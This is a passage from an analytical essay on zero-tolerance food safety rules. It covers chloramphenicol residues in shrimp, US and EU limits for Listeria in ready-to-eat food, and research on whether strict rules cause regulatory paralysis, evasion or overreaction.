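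The cancer estimate doesn't cover aplastic anaemia, the main reason for the ban. Hanekamp and Wijnands put the risk of aplastic anaemia from medical use at one case in 10 million, a tenth of their benchmark for tolerable risk. This must be an average over the whole population, most of whom never take the drug, because they also give a risk of about one in 30,000 per course of treatment. Nobody has shown that this risk falls with dose, but if it fell in proportion, a 150-million-fold reduction in dose would turn one in 30,000 into about one in 4.5 trillion.

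Eye drops provide better evidence. Patients absorb 20 to 50 times as much chloramphenicol from them as the heavy seafood eater gets from typical contaminated shrimp, and probably more, since the estimate leaves out absorption through the nose and gut. Two studies covering more than 400 people with aplastic anaemia found none who had used the drops. By the rule of three, the drops could still cause up to about 0.75% of cases. An American register also received 23 reports of blood disorders in patients who used chloramphenicol in their eyes, though a report alone doesn't show that the drug was the cause.

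Hanekamp points out in the Global Seafood Alliance's *Zero tolerance both problematic, ‘ever-moving’* that the UN agencies' committee had concluded by 1993 that residues giving the same exposure as eye drops would not demonstrably change how often the disease occurs. In 2004 the committee was more cautious, judging that people had probably taken in less from contaminated seafood than patients absorb from the drops, but that nobody could estimate the resulting risk. The typical shrimp was therefore very probably harmless, though the eye-drop studies are better evidence for this than a large ratio between two doses.

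### From performance limit to reference point

The EU first tried to harmonise testing across its laboratories. In 2002 it introduced the "minimum required performance limit", the smallest amount that every official laboratory must be able to detect and confirm, and in March 2003 it set this at 0.3 micrograms per kilogram for chloramphenicol. The limit did not permit residues in food, so a laboratory that could confirm 0.1 micrograms per kilogram still had to treat that amount as a violation. Balogh thought that the measure achieved the opposite of harmonisation, because whether a shipment passed still depended on which laboratory tested it.

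In January 2005 the European Commission applied the same number to imports. Authorities had to reject food containing 0.3 micrograms of chloramphenicol per kilogram or more. Food with less could be sold, but officials had to record the finding. If they confirmed a pattern, such as four low findings from one origin within six months, they had to tell the Commission and the other member states. The Commission and member states later agreed to treat food produced inside the EU the same way.

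The 0.3 figure was based on what laboratories could measure, not on toxicity. A 2009 law provided for "reference points for action", and EFSA developed a method for checking whether a reference point also protects consumers. The method estimates how much of a substance people would eat each day if their food contained the lowest level laboratories can confirm, then compares that amount with a cautious daily intake. For a substance that may damage DNA, that intake is 0.0025 micrograms per kilogram of body weight, or 0.15 micrograms for a 60-kilogram adult.

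EFSA excludes drugs that cause aplastic anaemia from this shortcut and requires a separate assessment for them. Applying the shortcut to chloramphenicol anyway shows how little margin there is. Half a kilogram of seafood at the EU's present limit of 0.15 micrograms per kilogram contains 0.075 micrograms, half the cautious intake. Knutsen and colleagues give 2 kilograms of milk as the amount for an adult who consumes a lot of dairy. At the same concentration, that milk would contain 0.3 micrograms, twice the cautious intake.

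*Commission Regulation (EU) 2019/1871* (2019) halved the reference point to 0.15 micrograms per kilogram and gave laboratories three years to prepare. The new figure has applied since November 28, 2022. Because EFSA's separate assessment had left uncertainties, the European Commission wanted more sensitive tests so that authorities could enforce the lowest possible concentrations. Aresta, De Vietro and colleagues (2026), in *Chloramphenicol Residue Analysis in Food and Environmental Matrices*, confirm that 0.15 was still the EU's figure in April 2026 and stress that it is not a toxicological threshold.

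The European Commission must review reference points regularly to keep them at the lowest level official laboratories can achieve. The legal limit therefore still follows the detection limit, but it changes in announced steps and is the same for everyone. Shrimp with 0.25 micrograms of chloramphenicol per kilogram, the Dutch average, could be sold in 2021 but can't be now.

Food below the reference point may be sold, but a confirmed finding still has consequences. The national authority must:

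- investigate whether someone has illegally treated the animals, and act against any violation it establishes;
- keep a record of the finding;
- inform the Commission and the other member states if findings from the same operator form a suspicious pattern.

For imports, the Commission then raises the pattern with the exporting country. Authorities must notify the EU's rapid alert system only of findings at or above the reference point.

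Hanekamp and Wijnands had proposed a fixed threshold of 0.5 micrograms per kilogram for banned drugs, based on research on trace additives in food. This threshold would have let through about half of the seafood in the Irish alerts. It would also have stopped the limit from falling whenever instruments improved, which was their main aim.

### Chloramphenicol from soil

Scientists discovered chloramphenicol in 1947 in a soil bacterium, *Streptomyces venezuelae*, from a field near Caracas. *New Insights into Chloramphenicol Biosynthesis in Streptomyces venezuelae ATCC 10712* states that several soil bacteria make the drug, although the researchers couldn't get strain ATCC 10712 to do so in their laboratory. The ban was based on the assumption that chloramphenicol in food came from a farmer who had used it.

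When researchers added the bacterium to sterilised soil in 1952, it produced up to 1.12 milligrams of chloramphenicol per kilogram. They found none in ordinary soil from 91 sites, but their most sensitive test could not detect less than 50 micrograms per kilogram, far above the levels that later raised concern in shrimp. By 2004 nobody had repeated the work with modern instruments. The expert committee calculated that the concentrations seen in the laboratory would be enough to explain occasional traces in free-ranging livestock that swallow soil. The committee called this explanation an unexplored hypothesis, and its calculation did not cover shrimp.

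By 2013, chemists had reported natural chloramphenicol in herbs, grass and crops. The review *Immuno-PCR in the Analysis of Food Contaminants* acknowledges that soil bacteria may put it into plants and that enzyme-based supplements for food and feed may also contain it. In *Antibiotics exposure and health risks*, Hanekamp and Bast (2015) proposed basing a threshold on the amounts naturally present in food.

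Human medicine is another possible source. German researchers found chloramphenicol in one of ten samples of treated sewage, four of 52 of surface water and none of 59 of groundwater. Hanekamp expected more in Asian waters, because people there use more of the drug. Residues from past farm use are a less likely explanation. The committee concluded that they should disappear within months of a ban, except in dry dust. Dust from a German pig barn still contained the drug after more than ten years in storage.

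Laboratories can also report chloramphenicol in samples that contain none. Hanekamp describes a German trial in which half of the laboratories reported the drug in shrimp to which nobody had added it. He allows that the shrimp might have contained a natural trace, which would also be a problem for the zero-tolerance rule. Current standards allow a confirmatory test to give a false positive for up to 1% of clean samples.

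How strongly a trace of chloramphenicol points to illegal use depends on how often traces occur without it. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 consignments come from treated ponds and that the test detects all of them. If one in 1,000 untreated consignments also has a detectable natural trace, about 91% of positive results come from illegal use. If a more sensitive instrument finds natural traces in one in 20 untreated consignments, that share drops to 17%, even though farmers' behavior hasn't changed.

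The EU has already faced this problem with nitrofurans. Animals break these drugs down quickly, so laboratories look for what remains, including a compound called semicarbazide. But crayfish contain semicarbazide naturally, and plastic seals in jar lids can release it into food. For crayfish, authorities now apply the semicarbazide limit only if they also find a residue of another nitrofuran. In November 2024 the Commission extended this exception to milk powder, gelatine and several other products in which processing creates the compound. The regulation has no similar exception for chloramphenicol.

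### The case for a strict rule

Shrimp farmers have a strong reason to use banned antibiotics. Young heard in Southeast Asia that a farmer could lose one crop in three and still make a good profit, and that cheap drugs might save the third crop too. He worried less about the residue in a single meal than about bacteria becoming resistant to antibiotics that doctors need, a harm that is not counted in a risk estimate for eating the shrimp.

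A small residue can also be the remainder of a large dose. Wongtavatchai and colleagues report that a farmer may have to wait from 15 days to well over 30 before residues reliably fall below 1 microgram per kilogram. A farmer who treats animals shortly before sale is therefore likely to fail a sensitive test, and the committee thought such tests had made illegal use "no longer attractive". If the EU had based its limit only on the danger to consumers, farmers could have used the drug and waited until the residue was low enough. As with Sudan I in chilli powder, a trace can be good evidence of misconduct even when it is too small to hurt anyone. In 2019 the European Commission likewise warned that reference points must not become a "pretext for condoning" illegal use.

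Hanekamp replied that food safety law should protect health and leave fraud to other laws, and that a test at these levels can't distinguish fraud from contamination. The second objection is a strong reason not to punish a farmer for a single trace, but a much weaker reason not to investigate, because investigators can look for the drug on the farm or for repeated findings from the same supplier. The current rule requires an investigation at any confirmed level, so the EU no longer has to keep harmless food off the market to follow up a suspicion.

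Investigations are harder when the pond is in another country, where European officials depend on the local government. Rejected shipments gave that government a financial reason to act. Thailand built its testing programme to save its exports, and the EU relaxed its controls once the programme worked. But better testing doesn't justify destroying shrimp that was very probably safe to eat. The strict policy hasn't ended the problem either. Aresta and colleagues report that laboratories still find chloramphenicol in farmed seafood, and they attribute its presence in the environment partly to continuing illegal use.

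## Listeria in ready-to-eat food in the United States and Europe

The United States has a zero-tolerance rule for the bacterium *Listeria monocytogenes*, as Europe had for chloramphenicol. The European Union allows up to 100 *Listeria* bacteria per gram in much ready-to-eat food. This is the nearest thing to a comparison of two rules for one hazard, although the two food systems also differ in other ways.

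Listeria lives in soil, water, plants and food factories. In healthy people it usually causes at most fever and diarrhoea. In listeriosis, the serious form of the disease, it spreads from the gut to the blood, brain or womb, and 20 to 30% of patients die. The United States has roughly 1,600 cases a year, mostly among vulnerable people. *Alternative approaches to the risk management of Listeria monocytogenes* (Farber, Zwietering and colleagues, 2020) describes a French study in which pregnancy multiplied the risk by 116, age over 74 by 20, and one form of leukaemia by more than 1,000. People under 65 with no underlying condition made up three-quarters of the population but 10% of the cases and 2% of the deaths.

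Unlike a drug residue, Listeria can multiply after the food leaves the factory, even in a refrigerator. FDA's 2003 *Quantitative Assessment of the Relative Risk to Public Health from Foodborne Listeria*, produced with the Department of Agriculture, puts deli meats in the class of foods where Listeria grows fastest, with numbers rising by about 58% a day or more. At 58% a day, ham with one bacterium in 25 grams would have 100 per gram after 17 days and 10,000 per gram ten days later. Listeria doesn't grow in frozen food such as ice cream, very dry food such as crackers, or fairly acidic food (a pH of 4.4 or less) such as yogurt.

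### The two rules

The US rule dates from an outbreak in the mid-1980s, when contaminated Mexican-style cheese made 142 people ill and killed 48 of them. At the time, laboratories could detect Listeria in dairy food but not measure how much was present, so the detection limit became the legal limit, as it did for chloramphenicol. The FDA treats a ready-to-eat food as unlawful if a laboratory detects any Listeria in either of two 25-gram samples. According to Farber and colleagues, the plan was to test ten samples, but a typing error changed the number to two. One bacterium in 25 grams is 0.04 per gram, 2,500 times less than the European limit. The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), which regulates meat and poultry, also has a zero-tolerance rule, which covers even meat that has only touched a contaminated surface.

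The European limit is in colony-forming units (CFU), the number of colonies that grow from a sample spread on a plate. The limit depends on the food and on what the producer can prove.

| Food | Limit | Samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US (FDA): all ready-to-eat food | Not detected in 25 g | 2 |
| EU: food for infants or for special medical purposes | Not detected in 25 g | 10 |
| EU: food in which Listeria can't grow | 100 CFU per gram | 5 |
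| EU: food in which it can grow, if the producer has shown that it will stay within 100 until the end of shelf life | 100 CFU per gram | 5 |
| EU: food in which it can grow, if the producer has not shown this | Not detected in 25 g | 5 |

The last row changed on July 1, 2026. Before then, the "not detected" test applied only until the food left the producer's control. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2024/2895* (2024) extended it to the whole shelf life, because the old text set no criterion for the same food once it was in a warehouse or shop. Smoked salmon found in a shop with 20 CFU per gram now fails if the producer has never shown how far Listeria grows in it. For a producer with good evidence, the limit is still 100 CFU per gram. Some accounts greatly exaggerated the change. Food Manufacture's *Misinformation circulates around new EU Listeria rules* (2026) quotes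 a warning about them from Karin Goodburn, who heads Britain's Chilled Food Association and is one of Farber's co-authors.

Europe also has a zero-tolerance rule, but uses it partly to penalize companies for missing data. A company can get a looser limit by studying its product more closely. According to *Is your lunch salad safe to eat?*, European law classes a food with a shelf life under five days as unable to support Listeria growth, regardless of whether Listeria grows in it.

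The US rule is strict about what counts as a failure, but a contaminated batch can still pass easily if few samples are tested. If a tenth of the 25-gram portions in a batch contain Listeria, the batch passes a two-sample test 81% of the time, a five-sample test 59% of the time and a ten-sample test 35% of the time. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, two clean samples can't exclude contamination in three-quarters of the portions.

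### The limit that the FDA drafted and dropped

In 2004, fifteen US food trade associations petitioned the FDA for a limit of 100 CFU per gram in foods where Listeria can't grow. The agency proposed nearly the same limit in *CPG Sec 555.320 Listeria monocytogenes* (2008), a draft guide for its enforcement staff. The FDA would still have condemned foods that support growth if it detected any Listeria, but it would have acted on other foods only at 100 CFU per gram or more. Supporters hoped that manufacturers would reformulate products to qualify for the higher limit, for example by adding acid to a deli salad, because several risk assessments had found that preventing growth cuts the risk at least a thousandfold.

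The 2008 draft never took effect, and the FDA's copy is still marked "Not for implementation". In January 2017 the agency issued a revised draft without the limit of 100, according to Farber and colleagues.

New evidence had made the FDA less sure that low doses were safe. Researchers had found that strains of Listeria may differ 10,000-fold in their ability to cause disease. In 2015, a US outbreak was also traced to ice cream, which the draft had listed among the foods that don't support Listeria growth. Investigators detected Listeria in 2,307 of 2,320 samples, but 92% of the contaminated samples had fewer than 20 bacteria per gram, so most of that ice cream would have met the proposed limit.

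Farber and colleagues reply that the known patients probably got the infection from milkshakes, not from the ice cream as sold. That may reconcile the cases with the theory that illness requires growth, but it doesn't fully justify the limit. People make milkshakes from ice cream, so a regulator who sets a limit for "foods that do not support growth" has to allow for what happens to those foods after purchase.

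Frozen vegetables raise a similar problem. A packet of peas may carry cooking instructions, but some people thaw the peas and eat them in a salad. Whether the zero-tolerance rule applies depends on whether such peas count as ready-to-eat. Under the 2008 draft, they might, despite the instructions. An FDA advisory committee considered the question in 2015 and couldn't agree, while the Scottish food authority simply reminded consumers to cook the vegetables.

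### Where the illness comes from

No study has given Listeria to volunteers to measure how many fall ill, so for the 2003 assessment the US agencies took the relationship between dose and death from experiments on rodents. They then adjusted it until the model predicted about as many human deaths as the country had, and used the model to rank 23 kinds of food. FSIS (2003) noted that an earlier draft had already ranked deli meats highest for illness and death per year.

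The UN's food and health agencies published an international assessment in 2004. FAO/WHO's *Risk assessment of Listeria monocytogenes in ready-to-eat foods* uses a simple formula for the chance that a serving causes listeriosis:

P = 1 − e<sup>−*r* × dose</sup>

Here *r* is the chance that a single bacterium causes the disease. For susceptible people the assessors used 5.85 × 10<sup>−12</sup>, or about one in 170 billion. When P is small, it is almost exactly *r* × dose, so ten times as many bacteria carry ten times the risk. Heavily contaminated servings therefore cause a share of the illness equal to their share of all the Listeria people eat.

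FAO's technical report, *Risk Assessment of L. monocytogenes in Ready-to-Eat Foods*, estimated that Americans ate 64 billion ready-to-eat servings and had 2,130 cases of listeriosis a year. Its model predicts 118 cases if every serving contained 10 CFU per gram and about 1,200 if every serving contained 100, still well below the estimated total. With a more realistic spread of contamination and perfect compliance, the model predicts 0.5 cases a year under the US limit and 5.7 under a limit of 100 CFU per gram. Almost all the illness therefore comes from servings that exceed both limits.

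A later European model gives similar results. In *Listeria monocytogenes contamination of ready-to-eat foods and the risk for human health*, Ricci, Allende and colleagues (2018) attribute 92% of cases to servings with more than 100,000 bacteria. In a 50-gram serving, that is about 2,000 per gram, twenty times the European limit of 100 CFU per gram. Breaches of that limit are also common. From survey data, the researchers estimate that Europeans over 75 may eat 55 million servings of meat products a year that exceed it.

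Suppose people eat 10 billion servings of ready-to-eat food a year, and 5% of the servings contain Listeria. Each serving is 31.6 grams, the size FAO/WHO used.

| Servings | Number | CFU per gram | Chance of illness per serving | Expected cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lightly contaminated | 499 million | 10 | 1 in 540 million | 0.9 |
| Heavily contaminated | 1 million | 1,000,000 | 1 in 5,400 | 185 |

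A programme that removed half the lightly contaminated servings would cut the share of positive samples from 5% to about 2.5% and prevent one case every two years. One that removed a tenth of the heavily contaminated servings would cut the share only from 5% to 4.999%, but it would prevent 18 cases every year. An agency that judged its success by the percentage of positives would choose the first programme, even though it prevents far fewer cases.

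Heavily contaminated servings were usually lightly contaminated earlier, which weakens the case against zero tolerance. Ricci and colleagues estimate that 37% of European cases would be prevented if Listeria stopped growing after the food left the shop. Listeria can grow in ham and smoked fish, so one bacterium at the factory can matter a great deal three weeks later, and a strict test there makes sense. The argument for a limit of 100 bacteria per gram is much stronger for food in which Listeria can't grow.

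Average risk figures also understate the danger to the most susceptible people. FAO/WHO put an organ-transplant patient's susceptibility at 2,584 times that of a healthy person under 65. If risk is proportional to dose, 100 CFU per gram is as dangerous to that patient as about 260,000 CFU per gram is to the healthy person. The European Commission wrote in its 2024 amendment that people with weakened immune defences cannot be exposed to Listeria at any concentration. However, the strictest European limit covers only food made for infants or for medical purposes, and most transplant patients presumably buy ordinary ready-to-eat food such as ham.

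The models are also not fully independent of one another. FAO/WHO calculated *r* from the American estimates of how much Listeria people eat, and warned that its dose-response model was only as valid as those estimates. Two of the six drafters of the FAO/WHO assessment worked for the FDA. The US agencies nonetheless described that assessment as independent of their own and its conclusions as compatible. The finding that rare, heavy contamination causes most illness is probably right, since it depends only on a response roughly proportional to dose and a very uneven spread of bacteria, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

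### Does one positive put companies off testing?

If most illness comes from servings too contaminated to be legal in either the United States or Europe, the better rule is the one that gets companies to find and prevent that contamination. FAO/WHO asked whether a looser limit might improve public health by encouraging better controls. Farber and colleagues go further and argue that zero tolerance gives US companies a strong reason not to look for contamination. Two of the eleven authors work for industry bodies.

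A company that tests its product and finds Listeria may have to recall it, even if the amount is tiny. In August 2026, for example, the soup maker Kettle Cuisine recalled 3,240 tomato bisque kits after routine testing gave a presumptive positive, a screening result that still has to be confirmed. NewsOne's *Here Are All The Major US Food Recalls This Year* (2026) reported no confirmed illnesses. If a company doesn't test, it sells the batch, and most likely nobody traces an illness to it. Testing the surfaces that food touches is more useful because it can show where Listeria is living in the factory, but it is riskier for the company because one positive can implicate everything that has touched the surface.

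Companies can reduce this risk by holding a batch until the results come back. If the test is positive, the company destroys or reprocesses the batch, with no public recall. Holding takes up storage space and uses up several days of shelf life, which matters most for fresh food.

Companies can also test for the whole *Listeria* genus, which includes harmless relatives of *Listeria monocytogenes* that live in the same damp places. Because the test doesn't show which species is present, a positive result gives the company a reason to clean without proving that its food is unlawful. The test also gives a more sensitive warning. In one New York survey, 23.4% of samples from urban environments contained some kind of *Listeria*, but only 4.4% contained the dangerous species. FSIS lets meat companies use the genus test without going on to identify the species, and the FDA moved towards the same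 approach in 2017. This approach lets a company learn about a problem it might otherwise have avoided finding, and fix it before anyone falls ill. A hostile observer could still call it evasion, because the company chooses a test that can't identify the prohibited species.

FSIS went further after 2002, when turkey deli meat made 54 people ill, killed eight and led to a recall of more than 30 million pounds of food. It kept zero tolerance for the product but tied the amount of government testing to what each factory does after cooking, when ready-to-eat meat usually picks up Listeria:

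- Factories that both kill Listeria after cooking (by heating the sealed package, for instance) and add something to stop it growing get the least testing.
- Factories that do one of the two get more.
- Factories that rely on cleaning alone get the most.

The killing step normally has to remove at least 90% of the bacteria to count, according to the review *Listeria monocytogenes—Can We Reduce or Eliminate It From Food Commodities?*

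The share of FSIS meat and poultry samples with *Listeria monocytogenes* fell from 0.76% in 2003 to under 0.2% in 2017. Farber and colleagues credit the new rule and the emphasis on testing factory surfaces. That is plausible, but FSIS samples riskier factories more often, so its results don't represent all meat. The percentage of positives is also a poor measure of the rare heavy contamination that causes most illness. The national illness rate had already dropped by about half between 1998 and 2001, before the new rule, and has not fallen much since.

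FSIS, which critics hold up as the model for the FDA, also has a zero-tolerance rule, and this complicates their argument. If companies under FSIS test their factories energetically, zero tolerance for the product doesn't have to discourage testing, provided that the regulator rewards precautions and lets companies act on early warnings without incriminating themselves. The FDA's problem may lie more in how it treats a company's own test records than in the zero limit. Nobody seems to have counted how many tests companies skip because of the rule, and the prediction that they would test more under a looser rule comes partly from people who want that change.

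Farber and colleagues have a good answer to the charge that a limit above zero must be laxer. They propose a three-class sampling plan, which sorts samples into clean, marginal and unacceptable and allows a few marginal ones. Suppose the plan requires ten samples and allows one to have a trace of Listeria but none to exceed 100 CFU per gram. If 10% of the portions in a batch have traces, this plan rejects the batch 26% of the time, compared with 19% for the present two-sample test. If instead 5% of the portions are heavily contaminated and the rest are clean, the figures are 40% and 10%. The improvement comes from the extra samples, though, and the FDA could also take ten samples under zero tolerance.

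### Illness rates on the two continents

In 2015 the EU had 0.46 reported cases of listeriosis per 100,000 people and the United States 0.24, according to *Current Knowledge on Listeria monocytogenes Biofilms in Food-Related Environments*. The lower American rate may not be due to zero tolerance, because Britain followed the European rule and had a rate close to the American one. Britain's rate also held steady or fell between 2007 and 2018, while the EU's rose. When Codex Alimentarius, the international food-standards body, approved its Listeria guidelines in 2007, it accepted that both approaches could coexist, partly because illness rates in the EU and the United States were comparable.

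The age of a population can change these rates even if the food stays the same. Farber and colleagues cite a forecast that the US rate would rise from 0.25 in 2010 to 0.32 in 2030 because of population changes alone. Ricci and colleagues judged that a growing share of susceptible people over 45 was a likely cause of Europe's increase between 2008 and 2015. They thought better surveillance and greater consumption of ready-to-eat food were each about as likely as not to have contributed. The evidence on whether the food had become more contaminated was inconclusive. Northern Europeans also eat far more cold-smoked fish than Americans do, and it is one of the riskier foods per serving. Because of these other differences, a twofold gap in illness can't show which limit works better. The 16% rise in EU cases from 2021 to 2022, which the European Commission gave as a reason for its amendment, can't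 show this either.

The stricter American limit did not prevent a recent outbreak in which chilled meals made with contaminated pasta infected 28 people in 19 states between August 2024 and November 2025. Seven died and one pregnant woman lost her baby, according to official figures in Food Poisoning Bulletin's *Prepared Pasta Meals Listeria Outbreak Ends With 28 Sick 7 Dead* (2026). Routine sampling had found the outbreak strain in March 2025. The first recall came in June and the full recalls in September and October, as Daily Hornet's *Listeria Outbreak in Trader Joe's, Albertsons Pasta Meals Ends with 7 Deaths* reported.

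The outbreak gives little support to either side's preferred limit. Defenders of zero tolerance can point out that sampling found the strain, and that a laboratory looking only for more than 100 CFU per gram might have passed the same food. Critics can answer that zero tolerance was in force throughout and that people had been falling ill for seven months before the finding. But Listeria can grow in a chilled pasta meal, so US critics don't want a limit of 100 for this kind of food, and a European producer without evidence of control would also have had to meet the "not detected" test. The six months between the finding and the full recalls probably mattered more, because the same pasta had gone into meals under several brands and most of them stayed on sale.

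## Whether zero-tolerance rules cause paralysis, evasion or overreaction

The cases so far differ in too many ways to show what zero tolerance does in general. Other research covers how agencies regulate many chemicals under strict laws, mostly in American workplaces, air and food. Some of those laws don't require zero risk, so the evidence from them applies to zero-tolerance rules only by extension.

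### Paralysis: strict rules and few of them

In *Does Overregulation Cause Underregulation?* (1981), the policy analyst Mendeloff argued that US agencies issued too few safety rules because they made the rules so strict. A stricter rule costs industry more, so companies are more likely to sue. Officials then need more proof, which takes more staff and time. If the law allows only a rule so strict that officials think it would do more harm than good, they may prefer to issue none. Mendeloff also thought politicians would limit the total cost they imposed. Many who would make an industry spend $1 billion a year to prevent 100 fatal cancers would probably balk at $100 billion to prevent 10,000.

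He first described the backlog of hazards awaiting regulation. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, had dealt with 23 health hazards, 14 of them in a single proceeding that set no exposure limits. The government's research institute for workplace health had recommended new or lower limits for more than 30 others. The EPA had regulated four toxic air pollutants since 1970. It had to protect health from these pollutants "with an ample margin of safety" regardless of cost, which for a carcinogen might mean zero exposure.

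He also had estimates, by the economists John Morrall and Ivy Broder, of what five OSHA standards cost.

| OSHA standard | Average cost per cancer death averted |
| --- | --- |
| Arsenic | $20.2 million |
| Benzene | $18.9 million |
| Coke-oven emissions | $4.5 million |
| Acrylonitrile | $3.5 million |
| Asbestos | under $200,000 |

Asbestos accounted for almost 90% of the deaths averted. For comparison, the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs implied a value of roughly $200,000 to $5 million per death averted. The last part of each reduction also costs more per death averted than the average. OSHA cut the acrylonitrile limit from 20 ppm to 2, and Mendeloff thought the step from 3 ppm to 2 probably cost at least twice the average.

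He suggested that an agency might do better by issuing five rules a year that each halve exposure to a different chemical than by issuing one that cuts exposure to a single chemical by 95%. If the chemicals are equally dangerous and risk is proportional to exposure, the five rules remove 2.5 times the risk posed by one chemical, while the strict rule removes 0.95 times that risk.

Mendeloff expected labour and environmental groups to reply that strictness wins in the long run. If there are only 20 such chemicals, the lenient agency has regulated them all after four years and removed 50% of the risk, while the strict one has removed 19%. But unless the lenient agency then tightens its rules, the strict one overtakes it in the eleventh year and ends up removing 95%. Mendeloff thought this reply holds only if new hazards eventually stop appearing and a year of life saved decades from now counts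 as much as one saved today.

The backlog shows that agencies were slow but not why. The EPA's handling of vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic, is better evidence that zero-tolerance rules cause paralysis. The agency waited almost three years after the discovery that the gas causes cancer in people before setting an air standard. According to David Doniger, whom Mendeloff quotes, it did not want to flout the literal meaning of the law or to set a standard that would in effect close the industries involved. The law seemed to require such a standard, so officials delayed.

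Merrill describes similar pressure at the FDA. Officials knew they would lose discretion once they acknowledged that an additive caused cancer, so when a popular one came under suspicion, they were tempted to ask for more tests or another expert review. The agency asked the National Academy of Sciences to review cyclamate twice and saccharin three times. Some of those reviews may have been worthwhile, since the evidence on saccharin really was disputed.

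Mendeloff admitted that he had a "much weaker empirical case" for his claim that strictness had led to many deaths than for the logic behind it. He also listed other causes of delay, including new agencies' start-up problems and a shortage of good staff. ACUS (1987), the federal government's adviser on agency procedure, reported that OSHA had the resources to start only about two to five new rules a year. That partly supports Mendeloff, because strict rules take more staff time, but it also means that relaxing them might not have been enough. Mendeloff himself expected doubling or tripling the rule-writing budget to help more.

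It's also unclear whether agencies would write more rules if rules were easier to write. The Reagan administration wanted regulators to weigh costs and benefits, but Mendeloff saw little interest in bigger budgets for writing rules. After seventeen years, OSHA had completed only 24 rules on specific substances.

Cass Sunstein, a law professor, took up the argument in a 1990 article, "Paradoxes of the Regulatory State", and added that strict controls on new risks can raise total risk by keeping older and worse products in use, as happened with fungicides on hops. The EPA reviewed its old limits much faster after the pesticide reform of 1996 gave it a negligible-risk standard. This seems to support both points, but Congress had also given the agency a deadline, and the fourteen-year wait for a decision on chlorpyrifos came under the new standard.

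### A different claim about paralysis

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein calls the strong form of the precautionary principle "paralyzing" on logical grounds. This form requires regulating an activity even when nobody can show that it is likely to do significant harm. Sunstein objects that both regulating and doing nothing carry risks, so anyone who applied the principle consistently would have to reject every option.

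Mendeloff's claim is about how agencies behave, so records of their decisions could refute it. Sunstein's argument would hold even if every agency worked quickly, but it doesn't apply to most zero-tolerance rules, because they address only one hazard. An FDA official who finds that a dye causes cancer in rats knows exactly what the Delaney Clause requires, because the clause leaves out the risks of whatever replaces the dye. Sunstein's argument is therefore better evidence for overreaction than for paralysis.

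### Evasion and what the courts allowed

The FDA relied on the Delaney Clause only four times in the clause's first thirty years to keep a substance out of food. Merrill gives several reasons other than evasion, such as how few companies asked to sell an additive already known to cause cancer. But he also shows that the agency repeatedly found ways around the clause as tests improved.

PCBs, a family of industrial chemicals that cause cancer in animals, were getting into rivers and fish. If they counted as food additives, the Delaney Clause would make all the contaminated fish illegal. In 1974 the FDA reasoned that a pollutant does nothing useful in food and so can't be an "additive". Aflatoxin was harder to exempt. The mould that makes it grows naturally on peanuts, but a manufacturer who grinds the peanuts into peanut butter is arguably adding it to a food. When Merrill wrote in 1988, the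 FDA had never explained publicly why the clause did not apply to aflatoxin.

The agency defended other decisions more openly:

| Substance and date | Why the FDA did not apply the ban | What happened in court |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selenium in animal feed, 1973 | Tumours appeared only at doses that damaged the liver | Nobody sued |
| Lead acetate in hair dye, 1980 | Feeding studies were not "appropriate" tests | Nobody sued |
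| Carcinogenic impurities in dyes, 1982 | The clause covers the dye as a whole | Upheld in 1984 |
| Methylene chloride in decaffeinated coffee, 1985 | The risk was too small to matter | Case dismissed as premature in 1987 |
| Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, 1986 | The risk was too small to matter | Struck down in 1987 |

The courts accepted a narrow reading of a word that Congress had left open, such as "additive", but they refused to let the FDA find that a dye caused cancer and then disregard the finding. The Justice Department took a similar position on "no residue", saying that the FDA could choose the test but could not ignore a positive result. *Monsanto v. Kennedy*, one of the precedents the FDA cited for the two dyes, did not concern the Delaney Clause. Merrill doubts that the judges in that case realised they were dealing with a suspected carcinogen, since the FDA had deliberately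 avoided a definitive finding on whether the substance caused cancer.

Outcomes also depended on luck. The FDA gave the same reason for the coffee solvent as for the two dyes, but only the dyes got a ruling. No one challenged the reasoning about selenium in 1973, but the FDA rejected a similar argument for Red No. 3 in 2025.

Evasion is the best documented of the three effects. Merrill concluded that the FDA's exception for tiny risks was unlawful, even though he thought the policy wise and wanted Congress to repeal the Delaney Clause, which makes his conclusion somewhat more credible. He expected the policy to increase consumers' cancer risk only very slightly. But he could name several old additives that had survived because of the FDA's reinterpretations, and had trouble naming a new one that had gained approval. If he was right, the evasions mostly protected products already on the market,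 which makes them hard to defend as good science.

### Overreaction and the appeal of zero

"Zero-risk bias" is psychologists' term for preferring to eliminate one risk rather than reduce total risk by more. In 1993 Jonathan Baron, Rajeev Gowda and Howard Kunreuther asked people to rank three plans for two hazardous waste sites, one causing eight cancers a year and the other four. Two plans each prevented six cancers. The third prevented only five but eliminated the risk at the smaller site, and 42% of respondents ranked it above at least one of the better plans. In 1987 the economist Kip Viscusi and two colleagues asked shoppers about a household insecticide that injured 15 users in 10,000. The shoppers would pay more to reduce injuries from 5 to 0 than from 15 to 10.

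The preference for zero risk may be partly sensible, because a town can stop monitoring a site that is completely clean and a parent can stop locking away a product that is completely safe. Most participants in the waste study ranked the zero option last.

Dread can also make people less sensitive to probability. Sunstein cites an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid either a $20 penalty or a painful electric shock. As the chance rose from 1% to 99%, the typical answer rose from $1 to $18 for the penalty, but only from $7 to $10 for the shock. People who react to cancer or radiation as these participants did to the shock will want strong action at almost any probability. Sunstein adds that people tend to think of nature as benign, which may help explain why Congress banned carcinogenic additives but not the same molecules in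 coffee and basil. Merrill reports an estimate by Richard Doll and Richard Peto that nearly a third of cancers are related to diet, but no more than 1% to chemical additives, including pesticides.

These experiments help explain why voters and legislators like zero, but they don't show that the resulting laws do harm. That takes evidence about costs. Viscusi (2002) claims in *Safety at Any Price* that agencies with an unbounded financial commitment to safety frequently sacrifice lives, because people who pay for regulation have less money for their own health and safety. In 1994 he estimated that regulation causes one death for about every $50 million it costs. If people spend $5 million of their own money for each death they prevent, and put ten cents of every extra dollar towards health and safety, then losing $50 million of income cuts that spending by $5 million, enough to prevent one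 death. In 1999 Viscusi, Randall Lutter and John Morrall lowered the figure to $15 million, partly because poorer people smoke and drink more heavily.

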